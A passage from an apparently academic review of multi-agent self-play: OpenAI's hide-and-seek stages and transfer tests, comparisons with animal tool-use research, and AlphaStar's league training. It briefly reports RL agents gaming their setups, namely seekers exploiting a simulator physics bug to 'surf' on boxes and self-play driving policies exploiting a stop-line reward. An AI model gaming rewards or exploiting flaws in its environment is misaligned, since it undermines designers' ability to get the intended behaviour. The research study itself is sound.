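Such a split is some evidence of cooperation, because the hiders must do different things at the same time. They had the same network and reward but couldn't send messages, so each had to choose its job from what it could see and remember. However, a hider could learn to leave the ramps alone when its partner is heading for them without having any idea of a shared plan, as with the agents that camped in the enemy base in Capture the Flag.

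### Is surfing an invention or a bug?

Baker told Benson that surfing was probably the biggest surprise of the project, and told Quanta Magazine that it was exciting. But in their paper, Baker and colleagues mention it as an example of agents learning to exploit small inaccuracies in the environment's design, and they call for ways to build environments without such behaviour. Dharna and colleagues also treat it as a bug in the simulator.

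Box surfing can reasonably be called an invention. The seeker has to bring a box to a ramp, use the ramp to get onto the box, and then ride the box. No reward term favoured any of these steps, and nobody had shown the agents how to do them. The seekers also found a use for a ramp that the hiders had deliberately put out of reach. The first four strategies are less surprising, since a designer who puts boxes, ramps and locks into the game can roughly predict how they will be used. According to Quanta Magazine, the OpenAI team had predicted the chasing and the forts, and was not surprised by the ramps.

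The objection is that surfing, the crucial step, is impossible outside the simulator. A real robot that climbed onto a box and tried to surf would not move. This matters if the experiment is meant to produce skills for the real world, but much less if it is meant to test whether competition creates new problems, because the hiders had to respond to surfing whether or not its physics was realistic.

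Surfing is best described as an invention that depended on the designers' mistake of letting agents push themselves while off the ground. The agents could not tell this mistake from any other fact about their world, so they explored it in the same way. But the mistake affects how impressive the six stages are as a series. Without it, the seekers could not have surfed and the hiders would have had no surfing to defend against. The series might then have ended with ramp defence after 110 million games, as the researchers expected, unless the seekers had found another way in.

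How much an agent has to invent also depends on what it knows at the start. *AgentGarten* (2026) put agents based on pretrained models into a version of hide-and-seek. After each round, the agents wrote down what had worked and what hadn't, and passed these notes to the agents in the next round. Within a handful of games, they were blocking doors and climbing ramps. Their training data presumably included many ramps and barricades, so they had to work out how to use a familiar idea in a new place. OpenAI's agents started with random movements and had to discover the idea as well, which is one reason they needed so many games.

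### Who decided that there were six?

The agents moved from one stage to the next gradually, and they kept building forts after they started moving ramps. Researchers decided which changes to name as stages, and they could have chosen differently. For example, locking a ramp at the edge of the arena and hiding it inside the shelter are different tactics, but both count as ramp defence.

Other groups that trained agents on the game have reported fewer stages. *SRL* (2023), which describes a large-scale reinforcement learning system, used the full environment and lists four stages: running and chasing, locking boxes, using ramps and locking ramps. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also lists four, in a simpler version with a single room in one corner and agents that can see everything. Neither list includes surfing. The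 first four stages therefore have support from outside OpenAI, but the evidence for the last two comes mainly from OpenAI's own runs.

Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, tested whether a program would find the same divisions without being told about them. They recorded 100 games with each of four saved OpenAI policies, which people had labelled as running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. They then shuffled the recordings and removed the labels. The program grouped the games by how the agents behaved, and the groups matched the human labels well.

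The program did not follow the order of training exactly, though. It placed ramp defence slightly closer to fort building than to ramp use, even though ramp defence develops directly from ramp use. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that this is because the seekers have trouble finding the hiders both before they learn to use ramps and after the hiders learn to defend against them.

This test supports the labels, but it was fairly easy because OpenAI had chosen the four policies as clear examples of different strategies, from well-separated points in training. Such policies could be easy to tell apart even if the strategies had changed gradually. A harder test would check whether policies saved at regular intervals throughout training still formed separate groups.

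The number of stages is more a matter of judgement than their order. Someone else might count four or eight in the same recordings, but would still find each side responding to what the other had just learned. Seekers have no reason to climb ramps until there is a shelter to get into, and hiders have no reason to lock the ramps until seekers climb them.

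## What the six stages depended on, and why they ended

A losing side has a reason to change its strategy, but it may not find a better one. Baker and colleagues varied the training and the game to see what the hiders and seekers needed to keep countering each other's strategies.

### Scale and information

The standard network had 1.6 million adjustable settings, far fewer than current language models have. Each update used a batch of 64,000 stretches of play, each ten time steps long. The agents reached ramp defence, the fourth stage, after 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, which took 34 hours. At that speed, the 458 million games up to surf defence would take about five days.

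The 132.3 million figure differs from the 110 million games that Baker and colleagues give for ramp defence in their main account of the stages, and they don't explain why. The difference may come from separate runs or from a stricter test of when the stage had begun, so the timings are best read as approximate.

Halving the batch to 32,000 barely changed the number of games the agents needed, though training took longer. OpenAI reports that with batches of 16,000 or 8,000, they did not reach ramp defence within the allotted number of games, so longer runs might have succeeded. Small batches probably fail because the first successes are rare. Suppose a seeker gets over a wall by luck once in 5,000 stretches of play. A batch of 64,000 then contains about 13 such successes, but a batch of 8,000 contains only one or two, which chance events elsewhere can easily outweigh.

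The agents also depended on the value function, which normally sees the whole arena during training. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what each agent could see, the agents never got past ramp use with the same amount of computation. This makes sense because locking a ramp helps a hider much later, by preventing an attack in a part of the arena the hider probably can't see. Smaller choices mattered too. The agents needed far more games when each had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team.

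Batch size and the value function affect how well the agents search, but not which moves the game allows. If a run stops at ramp use for lack of computing power, the game may still allow further strategies.

### Rooms that change from game to game

Baker and colleagues also reduced the variety of the games, with the batch size held constant.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
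|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

Single hiders that started from random places on an open floor ran away and used boxes as movable shields.

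Baker and colleagues conclude that variety helps, even though it gives the agents more situations to master. The table supports a narrower conclusion. Fixing the team size and the boxes eliminated no stages as long as there were random walls, but removing the walls always eliminated at least two. The walls gave the agents building material as well as variety. A hider in a room may need only one box to close the doorway, while a hider on an open floor needs a complete ring of them. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to keep the same walls in every game.

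The simpler "quadrant" version comes close to that. It has a single room in one corner, with fixed interior walls, one or two doors, two boxes and one ramp. Only the doors and the starting positions vary. The agents still went through the first four stages, which suggests that having walls to build with matters a good deal in itself. Nobody can lock the ramp in this version, so the hiders learned to pull it into the room before blocking the doors. In one recorded game, one hider fetched the ramp while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate.

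### Food, and a trap nobody expected

In another version, the hiders could also earn points by eating food in the middle of the arena, but only while all of them were out of sight. They learned to build their fort around the food. The first four stages appeared again. The amount eaten fell as the seekers learned to chase, rose when the hiders learned to build, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned ramp defence. This is useful evidence that the forts worked, because it doesn't rely on the hide-and-seek score alone.

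Baker and colleagues then made the food disappear when eaten and reappear somewhere else in a central square, so the hiders needed a fort that covered the whole square. The size of the square made a large difference:

- When its sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, the large fort appeared after about 15 billion samples of play.
- At a fifth, it took about 45 billion.
- At a quarter, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

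A square with sides a fifth as long as the arena's covers 4 per cent of the floor, and lengthening them to a quarter raises that to only about 6 per cent. This modest increase in the size of the task was enough to make the agents settle for something easier. They had the same boxes and the same incentive to build, so the large fort may have been possible but too hard to find.

The food-protection game did not involve hiding. Two seekers earned points by collecting 50 pieces of food, and three hiders lost the same number of points. The hiders had the first 100 of 200 steps to prepare and could not move during the last 60. After about 70 billion samples, they learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box and closed the trap without blocking its teammates' way out. The researchers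 had expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible.

After the preparation phase, the hiders lost a point for each step they spent near the walls. Without this penalty, they learned the trap in half as many samples, and one hider stayed in the corner with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, they needed twice as many samples, and they learned to stay away from the wall and push the seekers with a long box.

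A change of rules can therefore produce a strategy that the designers did not foresee, without any error in the simulated physics. This change did not produce a longer series of strategies, however. Once the hiders have trapped the seekers behind a secure wall of boxes, the seekers cannot counter it, so the hiders have no new strategy to respond to.

### Who else has seen the stages?

OpenAI published the code for the game but not Rapid, the system it used for training. In May 2024, a user was still asking on the code's public issues page whether anyone could reproduce the training.

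The closest replication comes from *SRL*, which used the original game, network and training settings and reached ramp defence up to five times faster. The other publicly available training systems that its developers tried could not handle the task. With the same computing power, agents in an arena twice the size needed almost twice as long to reach ramp defence. Doubling the power to more than 15,000 processor cores roughly halved that time. The results stop at ramp defence, so they don't show whether a larger arena leads to anything new after that.

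*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* used a quadrant game with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Its method starts most games from positions the agents have visited before, favouring those where their predictions of the score are changing quickly or disagree. For instance, while the hiders are learning to build, many games start with a hider already inside the room. The agents went through all four stages with half the samples ordinary self-play needed. Yi Wu, one of the original hide-and-seek researchers, worked on both projects, so neither is fully independent of the original work.

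A third project is weaker evidence than its title suggests. In *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) trained agents that could fly, removed the ramps because flying agents don't need them, and reported chasing and fort building. But they planned to reward hiders for each door or window they closed, and trained them through four levels of increasing difficulty. Hiders trained without the levels only learned to run away. Closing a doorway is therefore not emergent in the sense used for OpenAI's agents. Kamal and colleagues also say that their hiders learned to make shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million for OpenAI's, but OpenAI's figure counts games of 240 steps each, or six billion steps in total.

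*Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019) was done at the same time as OpenAI's work and did not attempt to replicate it. Only the hider learned, and the seeker followed a fixed script. The basic hider learned to avoid capture for a whole game 45 per cent of the time, but it did not develop a series of strategies, which is expected when the opponent never changes. The opponent's difficulty still affected what the hider learned. A simple classifier was used to predict, from the hider's network, whether the seeker could see the hider. It was 63 per cent accurate for hiders trained with extra speed and a reward for staying out of sight, and 95 per cent accurate for hiders with the same reward and normal speed. The faster hiders could escape without tracking the seeker as carefully.

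The agents in *AgentGarten* were building shelters by the fourth five-game round and using ramps by the tenth, the same order as OpenAI's. This is weak confirmation because the agents were pretrained and the results come from one recorded run.

### Why the counter-moves ran out

Baker and colleagues called the range of strategies in hide-and-seek "inherently bounded" and thought there would probably be no more than six stages without changes to the game. Each earlier defence left the seekers something to use, first a ramp and then a loose box. Once the hiders lock every box as well as the ramps, the seekers have nothing left to move and cannot climb a wall without a tool. Unless the seekers find another fault in the simulator, a seventh stage would need a new object or a new action.

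The remaining contest is over speed. The hiders have 96 steps to lock everything, and teams of one or two often run out of time. Baker and colleagues think this is why the hiders' score kept falling after they had learned the defence. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes during preparation than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. Hiders can keep getting faster for a long time, but this only improves a strategy they already use.

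The quadrant game has a known Nash equilibrium. If the hiders bring the ramp inside and block every doorway in time, the seekers cannot get in, and neither side can do better by changing its play. A better training method reaches this point sooner, as one that used half the samples showed, but it doesn't give the agents anything more to learn afterwards.

Simple rules don't always lead to such an early end. Go fits Bansal and colleagues' claim that simple environments can produce complex behaviour better than wrestling does, because its equipment is just a grid and two colours of stone. Go also has a limit in principle, because a finite game of this kind has a best way to play, but nobody has come close to working it out on the full board.

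Hiders can take away all the seekers' options before the seekers are allowed to move. A Go player places only one stone per turn, so defending one corner means not playing elsewhere, and almost every defence leaves the opponent an opportunity. The number of possible situations cannot explain why competitors keep learning in Go but not in hide-and-seek, because agents and boxes that can stand anywhere on a floor also have an enormous number of arrangements. To keep competitors learning, a world probably needs defences that leave opportunities more than it needs more objects.

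### Larger worlds

Neural MMO, which OpenAI released in 2019 before the hide-and-seek results, had more space and more competitors, with up to 128 agents sharing a map where they had to find food and water and could fight one another. Crowding made the agents explore more of the map, as it did the simulated clams, and agents from larger populations did better in tournaments. Separate populations moved into different areas to avoid competition. But OpenAI did not report a series of strategies and counter-strategies like the one in hide-and-seek.

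Traffic is another rich setting. In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues described Gigaflow, which trains a single policy through self-play to control simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians, without examples of human driving. According to *TerraZero* (2026), this approach is appealing because the traffic becomes more competent along with the policy. But road users are only partly rivals, since they all lose by crashing. The variety in Gigaflow also came mainly from extra inputs that control how the shared policy behaves, according to *SHRED* (2026). *SHRED* gives each kind of road user its own way of moving, rewards and goals, so designers supply much of the variety there too.

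*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, using ideas from Gigaflow. In constructed tests, the policies almost always turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without collisions. They also ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. That reliance would be expected of a policy trained only with copies of itself. These policies performed worse than Gigaflow's on standard tests, so some of the faults may come from the project's smaller scale.

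*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports steady improvement with more training. It trained a student policy to imitate a Gigaflow policy. The student learned better when it controlled every car in the traffic than when it controlled only one. For example, the student learned to slow down behind a braking car and then steer around it. These gains mostly measure how well the student copies its teacher in a wider range of situations, not whether it finds new strategies.

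On real roads, new strategies may be undesirable. *SPACeR* (2025) points out that drivers trained by self-play can drift away from human habits and become unable to coordinate safely with people. It therefore adds a reward for driving in ways that are likely under a model of human behaviour. Strengthening this reward leaves the agents less room to invent new strategies.

*AgentGarten*, whose worlds are among the newest, includes a version of hide-and-seek but lists no strategy in it after ramp use. Its four other worlds set fixed tasks, and in three of them progress soon slowed. Two agents driving cars in opposite directions across a one-lane bridge cut their time from 71 seconds to 45 in three rounds, but only to 41 in the fourth. A pair of simulated sheepdogs penned all four sheep in the second round, so their count could not rise further. The exception was a wheel loader that had to move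 rocks and then park. It scored 30, 0 and 30 out of 100 in the first three rounds and 91 in the fourth, when it completed more of the same task. A coding agent can write further worlds for the system, but only from a picture or description that somebody provides, so the next challenge still comes from outside the competition.

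## Did the hide-and-seek agents learn to use tools?

Baker and colleagues put "tool use" in the title of their paper, understandably, since seekers drag ramps to walls. But the phrase can cover several claims. The weakest is that the agents used objects to reach a goal. A stronger claim is that they represented what the objects were for, and so could tell a useful ramp from a useless one. The most ambitious is that they had skills that would carry over to a new goal, such as building a shelter around something other than themselves. It matters which claims are true because a competition that teaches reusable skills achieves much more than one that teaches only moves for one game.

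Researchers who study animals have argued over the same claims for decades. Their definitions help in assessing the weakest claim, and their experiments show what might count as evidence for the other two.

### Ramps, forts and surfed boxes

The biologist Benjamin Beck's 1980 definition of tool use was long the standard. Under it, an animal uses a tool if it uses an unattached object to change the form, position or condition of another object, another organism or itself more efficiently. The animal must hold or carry the object during use or just before, and must be responsible for orienting it correctly.

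Shumaker, Walkup and Beck revised this in 2011 to include attached objects that the animal can still manipulate. Dani and Ramsey (2025) explain in *Tool Use Beyond Humans* that the revised scheme has a separate category, construction, for objects linked into something lasting, such as a nest, that the animal no longer holds as a whole once it is finished.

The computer scientists St. Amant and Horton (2007) proposed a different definition in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*. In theirs, the user controls a freely movable object either to change a target through a dynamic mechanical interaction, such as a blow, or to affect the flow of information, as when a gorilla tests the depth of water with a stick. Putting an object somewhere isn't enough, so a chimpanzee that puts on a researcher's lost hat has not used a tool.

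Applied to hide-and-seek, the definitions disagree.

| Behaviour | Beck | Shumaker and colleagues | St. Amant and Horton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragging a ramp to a wall and climbing it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Locking boxes together as a fort | Arguable | No, construction | Doubtful |
| Surfing on a box | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Pushing a seeker with a long box | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Using the ramp resembles a well-known case in which a chimpanzee stacks boxes and climbs them to reach fruit. Beck counted this as tool use, but St. Amant and Horton do not, because stacking and climbing are separate acts and neither is tool use by itself. They also point out that if the chimpanzee waited a long time before climbing, Beck's definition would no longer cover the behaviour, though nothing important would have changed.

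Biologists have had a similar dispute about the veined octopus, which carries discarded coconut shells and assembles them into a shelter. Its discoverers reported this as tool use in 2009, but Crain, Giray and Abramson (2013), in *A Tool for Every Job*, object that the discoverers never checked the behaviour against the definition they alluded to. The hiders' forts block the seekers' view, which might satisfy St. Amant and Horton's information clause. St. Amant and Horton count an orangutan that hides behind a branch as a tool user, but they assume it is holding the branch, and a hider lets go of its boxes. By this standard, the hiders that ran around an open floor holding boxes as shields were clearer tool users than the fort builders, although Baker and colleagues consider the shields less sophisticated.

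Although surfing could not happen in the real world, it fits the definitions better than climbing a ramp does, because the seeker holds the box throughout and the box carries it along. The locked ramp that the seeker climbs first is not a tool under Beck's definition or its 2011 revision, since the seeker can't move it. Dani and Ramsey similarly exclude the bumps on a boulder that help a climber, because they hold that tool use involves a user, a tool and a separate target. This requirement also makes it hard to count ramp defence and surf defence as tool use, because the hider acts directly on the ramp or box and does nothing further with it.

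The clearest case of tool use comes from the food-protection game, where some hiders used a long box to push the seekers into a corner. This also meets the much narrower definition of "tooling", which requires the user to keep holding the object while acting on the target.

Definitions of tool use commonly disagree. Crain and colleagues compared ten and found no criterion that all of them shared. St. Amant later wrote on Oxford University Press's blog that the 2011 definition had superseded his and Horton's. Under the 2011 definition, the seekers used tools and the hiders mostly built things, which is enough to establish the weakest claim.

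We can infer little from the agents' behavior about what went on inside them. Dani and Ramsey describe a 2011 experiment with woodpecker finches, only some of which use tools in the wild. The tool users did no better than the others on problems that tested their grasp of physical objects, even though the problems resembled their natural tool use.

### How crows and apes are tested

In the trap-tube test, an animal has to get food out of a horizontal tube without letting it fall into a trap. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews the results for New Caledonian crows, which make hooked tools in the wild. Three of six crows learned the task. These three still succeeded when researchers removed irrelevant cues, such as a blue rim around the hole, and they also solved a version on a table that looked quite different. But they failed with a tube that had two holes, where only the hole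 with a base trapped the food. They seem to have learned to keep food away from holes without understanding why.

In another experiment, researchers taught crows to push down a platform with their beaks to release food, then put the platform out of reach and gave them objects to drop on it. The crows dropped the objects but didn't prefer ones heavy enough to work. This suggests they were trying to make contact with the platform and had no concept of force.

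Failures like these are hard to interpret. Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares (2008), in *Tubes, tables and traps*, describe a capuchin monkey and a chimpanzee that learned the task, then kept avoiding the trap after the tube was turned upside down, which made the trap harmless. Avoiding a harmless trap has no downside, so this doesn't show that they misunderstood traps, even though it looks like they were following a rule without understanding it. *Decision-making flexibility in New Caledonian crows, young children and adult humans* warns against ranking one species below another until both have taken closely comparable tests. Taylor adds that crows can judge an object's weight by watching it move in a breeze, so the crows in the platform experiment may have known more about weight than they showed.

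A better way to test whether an animal represents a tool's purpose is to hide the problem while it chooses the tool. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave crows a short stick and placed three pieces of apparatus so that a crow could see only one at a time. The crow had to use the stick to get a stone out of a tube, ignore a second stick elsewhere, and drop the stone into a box to release food. Eight of the 11 crows that started with this version eventually reached the standard of 16 correct trials out of 20. In a harder experiment, some trials began with a stone that the crow had to take straight to the food, ignoring the other tools. Four of eight crows learned to handle the mix of trials. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, three of four crows chose different objects depending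 on which apparatus they had watched someone set up.

These crows practiced a good deal before the tests. Those in Gruber and colleagues' experiments averaged about 31 errors in the second stage of training alone. Still, the tests rule out a simple habit of picking up whichever tool worked last time.

To test whether apes could transfer what they knew, Martin-Ordas and colleagues gave 20 apes two trap problems that worked the same way, one in a tube and one on a platform. Twelve apes solved the platform problem, eight solved the tube problem, and five solved both. If the two abilities were unrelated, one would expect 12 × 8 / 20 = 4.8 apes to solve both, which is close to the actual result. Part of the difficulty may lie in handling the tool. Voelter and Call, in *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, cite evidence that apes do far better on trap problems when they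 don't have to use one. Poor transfer is therefore compatible with real tool use, and it would be unfair to dismiss the hide-and-seek agents because they also transfer poorly.

### Do the agents know what a ramp is for?

Baker and colleagues did not give the agents a test like the crows'. A seeker never had to choose between a ramp that reached the top of the wall and one that was too low, or to pick an object before seeing what the object was needed for.

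The paper reports a test of trained policies, without further training, in games with more objects or players than before. Training games always had two ramps and at most three hiders. With three or four ramps, or four to six hiders, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. Evidently the hiders had not just memorised a routine for two ramps. But they were still playing the same game for the same reward, and a rule such as "lock every ramp" would be enough to produce this result.

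The network's design also makes it easy for an agent to use a ramp without any idea of its purpose. The network processes all ramps in one way and all boxes in another, so the agent doesn't have to learn to tell them apart. It can learn that going to a ramp and then to a wall leads to reward without representing that the slope makes climbing possible. An experiment in *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues, 2011) suggests how to test for that understanding. The crows learned to drop useful objects into a tube of water to raise floating food, but did not learn to choose the rewarded objects when the link with food was arbitrary. Researchers could train seekers in a world where touching a coloured post opened the shelter, and see whether they learned this more slowly than using a ramp. If they learned both equally well, there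 would be little reason to think they understood ramps.

### Curiosity as an alternative teacher

To find out whether competition was needed for agents to start handling objects, Baker and colleagues trained other agents by intrinsic motivation. These agents had no opponents to beat. They received a reward for reaching unfamiliar states of the world:

reward = 0.1 / √N(s)

N(s) is the number of times the program has counted state s. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01, so the agent earns more by reaching new states.

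How much the agent moved the boxes depended on what the state included. When it included only the boxes' positions, the agent learned to move around the arena and push boxes to new places. When it also included their rotation and velocity, the agent moved them less. When it included everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agent moved them substantially less still. Another method did slightly better with these full observations. It rewards an agent when a network fails to predict the output of a second, random network.

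The number of possible states may explain why. The program divided each measurement into 30 ranges, so a box's position, which takes two numbers, has 900 combinations. Adding one number for rotation and two for velocity raises the total to 24.3 million, before the program compresses them. With so many states, almost anything the agent does produces a new one, so it has no particular reason to push a box across the room.

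OpenAI concluded that competition should work better than curiosity as worlds become more complex, because nobody has to choose which measurements are interesting. That is an advantage, but the game's designers still gave the agents a reason to use boxes by rewarding hiders for staying out of sight and including boxes that block the view.

Movement is a poor measure of how well the agents used the boxes. An agent rewarded for new rotations can spin a box on the spot, which adds nothing to the box's net movement. A hider that shifts a box slightly to close a doorway gets less credit than an agent that pushes the same box across the arena for no reason. Baker and colleagues call object movement an ambiguous statistic, since it doesn't show where the objects went. By this measure, agents trained with these two forms of curiosity did move boxes less as their observations grew richer. The forts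 are stronger evidence that competition taught something more useful, since the curious agents moved objects without any apparent plan.

### Five tests with new goals

Baker and colleagues then gave agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and the same actions. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with curiosity-trained agents and with networks that started from random weights. For four of the tasks, they replaced the last layer of each pretrained network and trained the agent on the new task with reinforcement learning. For the fifth, object counting, they froze the network and trained only a small classifier to predict the answer from the network's memory.

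| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes lock, using ramps to cross between rooms | Slightly better than both |
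| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Surround a fixed cylinder with eight boxes | Same final score as fresh networks, but slightly slower learning |

The hide-and-seek agents did best in three of the five tests, but by small margins. The shelter construction result counts most against the claim that they learned to use tools, because that test is the closest to fort building. Agents that had built forts over many millions of games learned to build shelters more slowly than networks trained from scratch.

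The task differs from building a fort. Hiders usually build around themselves and can use walls, whereas the cylinder stands in an empty room, away from the edges. The reward is also different. At every step, the agent loses 0.001 points for each of 100 lines of sight that reach the cylinder, up to 15 points over the 150 steps. But both tasks involve pushing boxes into a ring, so one would expect some of that skill to carry over.

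Sequential lock deserves more attention than it has had, because it is the only one of the five transfer tasks with ramps. Agents can use a ramp to reach a box in the next room, which is a new use for a skill learned in hide-and-seek. Their small advantage on this task is the best sign that ramp use transferred, but the score also depends on remembering which boxes they have visited, so the advantage could come from either ramp use or memory.

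Baker and colleagues also tested a policy saved from each of the six stages. If the stages built up general skills, the later policies should have done better. They did on lock and return, where the last policy scored 20 per cent higher than the first, and scores on sequential lock also generally improved. On the two construction tasks, a policy from the running-and-chasing stage, before the agents used any tools, did about as well as the later ones. On object counting, the earliest policy did much better than all the others, and the agents lost this ability as training continued.

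Competition therefore improved the agents' memory for places more clearly than their handling of objects. This fits the game reasonably well, since both sides have to navigate new rooms every time. But the six stages are famous for what the agents did with boxes and ramps, and there is hardly any sign that those skills improved outside the game.

### Tangled skills or no general skill

Baker and colleagues' explanation is that the skills are "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". On this view, the network has learned to place boxes precisely, but the skill is tied to the circumstances of hide-and-seek. The agents can reuse general features, such as representations of where things are, more easily than whole skills. OpenAI writes that the agents have a latent skill at moving objects but cannot use it elsewhere with only a little training.

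A detail of the tests makes this more plausible. Agents in hide-and-seek observe how much preparation time remains, and hiders do most of their building during that time. The new tasks had no preparation period, so Baker and colleagues set that observation to zero. A network trained on hide-and-seek may have associated zero with the end of building time. It would then have had to unlearn a habit of staying put before it could use its building skill, which could explain the slow start on shelters.

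A sceptic would say that the agents never had a general skill. They learned what to do with boxes when seekers were coming, and calling this a latent ability to build adds nothing unless it helps them build something else. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* similarly argues that open-ended learning systems mostly reuse a whole skill when a similar situation comes up, without breaking it into parts that they can recombine. This describes the hide-and-seek results well, though the paper is theoretical and does not test these agents.

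Curiosity-trained agents that had learned to handle boxes better also did better on shelter construction, which is some evidence for the sceptic. The test can apparently detect a transferable skill at moving boxes, so its difficulty alone doesn't explain why the hide-and-seek agents got no benefit. But the entanglement explanation would also predict this result, because the curiosity-trained agents had no opponents or preparation time to tie their skill to.

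Skills can transfer when designers separate them from the goal in advance. Dong and colleagues' table tennis robots (2026) had practised their strokes on varied targets, so they could reuse those strokes when self-play taught them where to aim. Swinging a racket is physical tool use, and the robots needed no new movements for the new goal. The hiders, by contrast, had only ever used boxes to stay out of sight. The sumo wrestler that stayed on its feet in simulated wind also transferred its skills, though its task involved no objects.

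Researchers could help decide between the two explanations by repeating the shelter test with the preparation clock running and comparing policies from the first and last stages. If the later policy now learned much faster, the skill was there and the original test had failed to bring it out. A larger experiment would train agents on many games that use the same boxes for different purposes, such as hiding, guarding food and blocking a path, then test them on a purpose they had not seen. Baker and colleagues expect skills to become more general as worlds become more varied. If the agents still built no better than fresh networks, entanglement would be hard to defend as the explanation.

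## League training: AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

In hide-and-seek, the hiders could eventually take away everything the seekers might use. Counter-moves are much harder to exhaust in games that people play professionally, and in 2019 two AI systems reached the top level in such games. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II in a "league" of agents with different roles. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 mostly by playing against itself on a very large scale.

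### Why StarCraft needed more than self-play

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, construct buildings and produce armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each player commands one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. Players see only what is near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions.

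Some units are good against others, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares to rock-paper-scissors. Plain self-play can therefore cycle through the same strategies without improving here too. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play didn't produce strong agents, partly because they played many of their games against old opponents they almost always beat.

StarCraft also makes new strategies hard to discover. An agent that fights well with ground units but has never used aircraft must construct the right buildings in the right order, then learn to control the aircraft they produce. Its clumsy first attempts will lose to a good ground army, so reinforcement learning makes further attempts less likely. Once every agent has stopped using aircraft, training no longer rewards learning to shoot them down either.

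DeepMind dealt with this by training on human games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes training a network for each race to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games, all from the top 22 per cent of players. Imitation alone produced agents that outranked 84 per cent of human players.

After the agents began competing, training still penalized them for departing from what the imitation policy would do. In some games, the main agents also received extra reward for following a strategy from a randomly chosen recorded human game, including the order of its first 20 buildings and units. AlphaStar's basic openings are not emergent in the sense used here, because people demonstrated them and the reward encouraged them.

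### Main agents and exploiters

Twelve agents trained at the same time for 44 days. Each race had one main agent, which was meant to beat everyone, and three exploiters, which looked for weaknesses in other agents. The system regularly saved frozen copies of all twelve, and by the end the league contained almost 900 players.

| Agent | Opponents | When the system saves a copy | Return to the imitation policy |
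|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (one per race) | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter (one per race) | Current main agents, or earlier versions if it rarely wins | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiter (two per race) | All past players | When it beats the whole league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After one copy in four, on average |

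A main exploiter can be useful without being a good all-round player. It might learn an early attack that any prepared opponent would stop, but that exposes a weakness if the main agents are unprepared. DeepMind compares this to a player who asks friends to practise particular strategies against them. Returning the exploiter to the imitation policy afterwards encourages it to find a different weakness instead of refining the same attack.

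League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Main exploiters don't train against them, so a league exploiter's own weaknesses can go unexploited.

### Choosing the opponents that still win

For games against past players, the league used prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours opponents the learner has trouble beating. If x_B is the learner's win rate against player B, the chance of drawing B is

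P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C), with f(x) = (1 − x)^p

The sum covers all the candidates, and p is a positive number that sets how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. The table shows the rule applied to three opponents with p = 2. It also shows an alternative weighting, x(1 − x), which favours opponents at about the learner's own level.

| Learner's win rate | Weight (1 − x)² | Share of games | Weight x(1 − x) | Share of games |
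|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

The rule matters most when a successful trick is rare. Suppose a main agent beats 899 players 90 per cent of the time and one exploiter only 20 per cent of the time. If every opponent were equally likely to be drawn, the agent would meet the exploiter about once in 900 games, and losing to it would barely lower the agent's overall win rate. With squared weights, it meets the exploiter about once in 15 games.

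Opponents can also be too strong to learn from, so main exploiters and struggling main agents used the x(1 − x) weighting. It favors evenly matched opponents, similar to the matchmaking in Capture the Flag.

### Results on the public ladder

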